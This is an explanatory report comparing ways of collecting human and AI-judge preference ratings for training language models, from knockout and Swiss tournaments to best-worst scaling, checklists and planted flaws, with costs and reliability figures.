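The three tournaments take 21 judgements, compared with 28 for all pairs. After one pass through the training data, the model trained with three tournaments scored 52.3 on a test of research reports, six points more than the model trained on all pairs. After a second pass, it scored 47.8 and the all-pairs model scored 50.6. A model trained with two tournaments per prompt, which take only 14 judgements, beat the all-pairs model after both passes. A model trained with four scored 46.3 after the first pass and 55.0 after the second. Swings this large make it hard to tell how many tournaments are best. One AI model both supplied the rewards and graded the test.

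A knockout compares the weakest responses least often. Four of the eight drop out after one comparison, while the two finalists get three each. Over three tournaments, a response that always loses its first match appears in three comparisons, and one that always wins appears in nine. Even if the judge never made a mistake, the two worst responses would both finish the three tournaments with zero points 63% of the time, because the second-worst can win a match only when the shuffle pairs it with the worst.

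Chess tournaments often use the Swiss system, which eliminates no one and pairs players with similar scores in each round. With eight responses and no mistakes, three rounds take 12 comparisons and identify the best response, the only one with three wins, and the worst, the only one with none. Of the other six, three tie on two wins and three on one. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also note that the method leaves the middle of the order less clear.

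In a simulation with 100 items, comparing every pair would take 4,950 judgements. With about 550, Swiss pairing estimated the items' true values better than the usual method of fitting a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs. The best version, which favours pairs whose result is hard to predict, used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. However, the items were only numbers, and the simulated raters' mistakes depended only on how close two items were in value, so the simulation did not include mistakes caused by skimming a response or missing an invented regulation.

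### A scale of stored answers

In *RankBuffer*, the AI judge places each response among stored answers, then ranks responses against each other only if they fall in the same gap between stored answers. This took about nine calls for each group of eight responses, though every placement call also included the stored answers. The strongest competing ranking method used more than twice as many judge tokens for almost the same result.

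The scale starts with four stored answers per prompt and grows during training. If a response is worse than every answer on the scale, the program can add it at the bottom, so the scale can gain kinds of bad answer it lacked at the start.

*RankBuffer* converts the final order into evenly spaced rewards, so it does not use the scale to record how bad each response was. A developer could keep the original placements as a rough record of severity.

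### The best and the worst of a small set

Best-and-worst choice makes raters look for a bad answer as well as a good one. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring* (Huang and Perez, 2018), anti-money-laundering experts picked the riskiest and least risky of four customer profiles. Huang and Perez liked the format partly because experts can "eye-ball" the extremes without weighing the profiles in between. This works well for obvious failures, but a rater who eyeballs four refund answers will probably miss an invented regulation in one of them.

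Because the rater never compares the middle two of four items, each item has to appear in several sets with different neighbours. Its score is the number of times raters picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. Suppose raters always pick correctly, and an item is better than a share F of all the items. In sets of s items, Huang and Perez show that its average score is

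Fˢ⁻¹ − (1 − F)ˢ⁻¹

With sets of four, an item at the bottom scores −1 and one that beats 10% of the others scores −0.73, a gap of 0.27. The gap between items that beat 50% and 60% of the others is only 0.15. The method therefore separates items near the top and bottom better than items in the middle.

Huang and Perez also simulated choices among 188 profiles to find the best set size. Sets of two gave the largest errors and sets of four or five the smallest, but sets of three were nearly as good. The simulation didn't make larger sets harder to judge, so it can't show how many long answers a person can handle at once.

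Sets of three may suit long answers better, since picking the best and worst of three puts all three in order. A developer can arrange eight responses into eight sets of three and four pairs so that every two responses appear together exactly once. Raters then read 32 responses, counting repeats, to judge all 28 pairs, instead of the 56 they would read if they judged each pair separately.

There is a little evidence that people agree more about the worst item than the best. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), one pair of annotators had a kappa of 0.56 for the best of four texts and 0.62 for the worst, and another pair had 0.51 and 0.65. The paper suggests this is probably due to the particular texts. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) describes 718 choices of the most and least intense sentences of praise from sets of four, but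 a single sentence is much easier to take in than a chatbot answer.

### Single ratings

Showing raters one response at a time ensures that they at least look at each one, because they can't turn to a better one on the same screen. But the scores often don't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 AI judges rate preferred and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts. Two of the strongest judges gave even the rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10. When the judges rated the same response ten times, the most consistent gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%.

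A finer scale reduces ties but may also reduce agreement with people's scores. Llama 3 70B gave the preferred and rejected responses the same score 43% of the time on a five-point scale and 27% on a ten-point one. However, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that AI judges' scores agreed most closely with people's on a scale from 0 to 5.

The order in which a scale lists its scores also matters. Developers often give an AI judge a list of what each score means, from 1 for poor to 5 for excellent. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) rearranged this list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would then pick each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 28% of the time.

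Xu and colleagues then compared scores from the usual order with averages over ten different orders. With four responses to each prompt, the top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the test. Some of these changes may come from ties. A judge given the same list ten times mostly repeats the same whole number, but averaging over different orders can separate responses that had tied. When a judge scored several qualities in one prompt, such as fluency and relevance, changing the order of the qualities moved one average score by as much as 0.80 points out of 5.

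Averaging over a few random orders fixes much of this. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders improved agreement with people about two-thirds as much as averaging over ten. Girrbach and colleagues instead average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Over ten tests, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at distinguishing better responses from worse ones from 76% to 80%, but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74% to 64%.

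### Checklists

A checklist makes the rater look for specific features in each response. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared checklists with pairwise choices on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for each task at three levels of quality. Then 51 lawyers either scored the documents against a checklist written by legal experts or picked the better of two.

| Result | Checklists | Pairwise choices |
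|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Individual judgements that favoured the better document | 54% | 67% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The checklists did badly partly because documents of different quality earned the same points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria.

But the pairwise choices may have depended heavily on length, since the better documents were usually longer. When the researchers rewrote the weaker document in 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have favoured the better document about 56% of the time, barely more often than with checklists. Favouring longer documents is not necessarily a bias, since a longer legal document may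 be better because it covers more. The short times are also suspicious, because a lawyer reading 240 words a minute can read only about 460 words in 1.9 minutes, across both documents.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether raters catch failures, because the researchers varied the documents' depth, precision and completeness but did not plant errors. The checklists subtracted points for invented material, so a lawyer who caught an invented regulation would have recorded it, whereas a pairwise choice would have shown only that the lawyer preferred the other document.

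### Checking each response for failures

A developer who mainly wants to catch rare failures can ask raters to say whether each response contains a serious error before they rank the responses. Unlike a ranking, the answers can show that none of the responses is acceptable. OpenAI's labellers answered similar questions for InstructGPT.

When prompts are meant to provoke harmful answers, all the responses to a prompt are often unsafe. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes raters who chose the better of two responses and also recorded whether each was safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the safety data. Without the safety labels, the reward model would have learned from these pairs only that one response was better than the other.

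Separate questions may also be easier to answer consistently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 69% of the time on which response was more helpful and 67% of the time on safety, but only 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference. Keeping the two judgements apart also lets the developer decide during training how much weight to give safety, whereas an overall ranking already has that weight built in.

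The rater has to check facts to catch a hidden failure. The instructions in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) tell annotators to search for information when a question depends on objective facts, and not to judge questions that need expert knowledge they lack. In one example, the question is how to capture a Florida panther. One response explains how to use tranquillisers, and the other warns that the animal is endangered and that capturing it has legal consequences. The annotator has to look this up to see that the second is correct. If looking up a regulation takes three minutes, checking one in each of eight responses adds 24 minutes to the task.

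Yes-or-no answers also have weaknesses. In visual search, people who had to say whether a target was present became reluctant to report rare ones, and raters might do the same with rare failures. Raters also answer inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict about harm on 18.6% of prompts. A "yes" also does not distinguish a wrong deadline from advice that could injure someone, so raters would need to grade the severity of each failure they report.

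### Measuring what raters miss

None of these formats shows how many failures the raters missed. To estimate this, a developer can plant known flaws among the responses and count how many of them raters report. Suppose the developer plants 100 invented regulations, and raters report 60 of them, along with 12 unplanted ones that a specialist confirms are invented. If the unplanted ones are as easy to spot as the planted ones, there were about 20, and raters missed about eight. With only 100 planted flaws, the true detection rate could easily be from 50% to 70%, which would put the number of unplanted ones between 17 and 24.

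The planted flaws must be as hard to spot as real ones. When GPT-5 gave two responses different scores, its order matched the reference scores 98% of the time if one was among Landesberg's deliberately unhelpful answers, but only 68% of the time if both were ordinary. A developer who planted only obvious flaws, such as answers about hotels among the refund advice, would overestimate how many real flaws raters catch.

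The developer also needs to plant several kinds of flaw, since raters may get better only at finding the kind they keep seeing. The developer should either keep the planted responses out of the training data or include them with the correct labels.

### The formats compared

Researchers have tested pairs, knockouts, stored answers, single ratings and checklists on model responses, mostly with AI judges; the main exception is *JudgmentBench*, which used lawyers. Developers have used separate safety questions with human raters on real training data, but the agreement rates and label counts above don't measure how many failures those raters missed. The evidence for the Swiss system, and for the best size of a best-and-worst set, comes from simulations.

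The table gives the cost of judging eight responses to one prompt once. "Read" counts repeats.

| Format | What each response gets | Cost | Reliability at the bottom | Record of severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | A place, perhaps after a skim | 1 judgement, 8 read | Doubtful if raters skim | None |
| All pairs | 7 comparisons | 28 judgements, 56 read | As many comparisons as at the top | None |
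| Three knockouts | 3 to 9 comparisons | 21 judgements, 42 read | The two worst often tie | None |
| Swiss system, three rounds | 3 comparisons | 12 judgements, 24 read | Finds the worst if the judgements are correct | None |
| Scale of stored answers | 1 placement, sometimes a local ranking | About 9 judgements, with stored answers to read each time | Depends on having bad answers on the scale | Rough, if the developer keeps the placements |
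| Best and worst, in sets of three and a few pairs | 4 appearances | 12 judgements, 32 read | Raters look for the worst directly | None |
| Single ratings | 1 score | 8 judgements, 8 read | Frequent ties | Yes, but scores bunch near the top |
| Checklists | 1 score per criterion | 8 long judgements, 8 read | Poor at ordering documents by overall quality in the legal test | Yes, for failures on the list |
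| Failure check, then a full ranking | 1 check and a place | 9 judgements, 8 to 16 read, plus time to look up facts | Separates reported failures from weak answers | Yes, if raters grade the failures |
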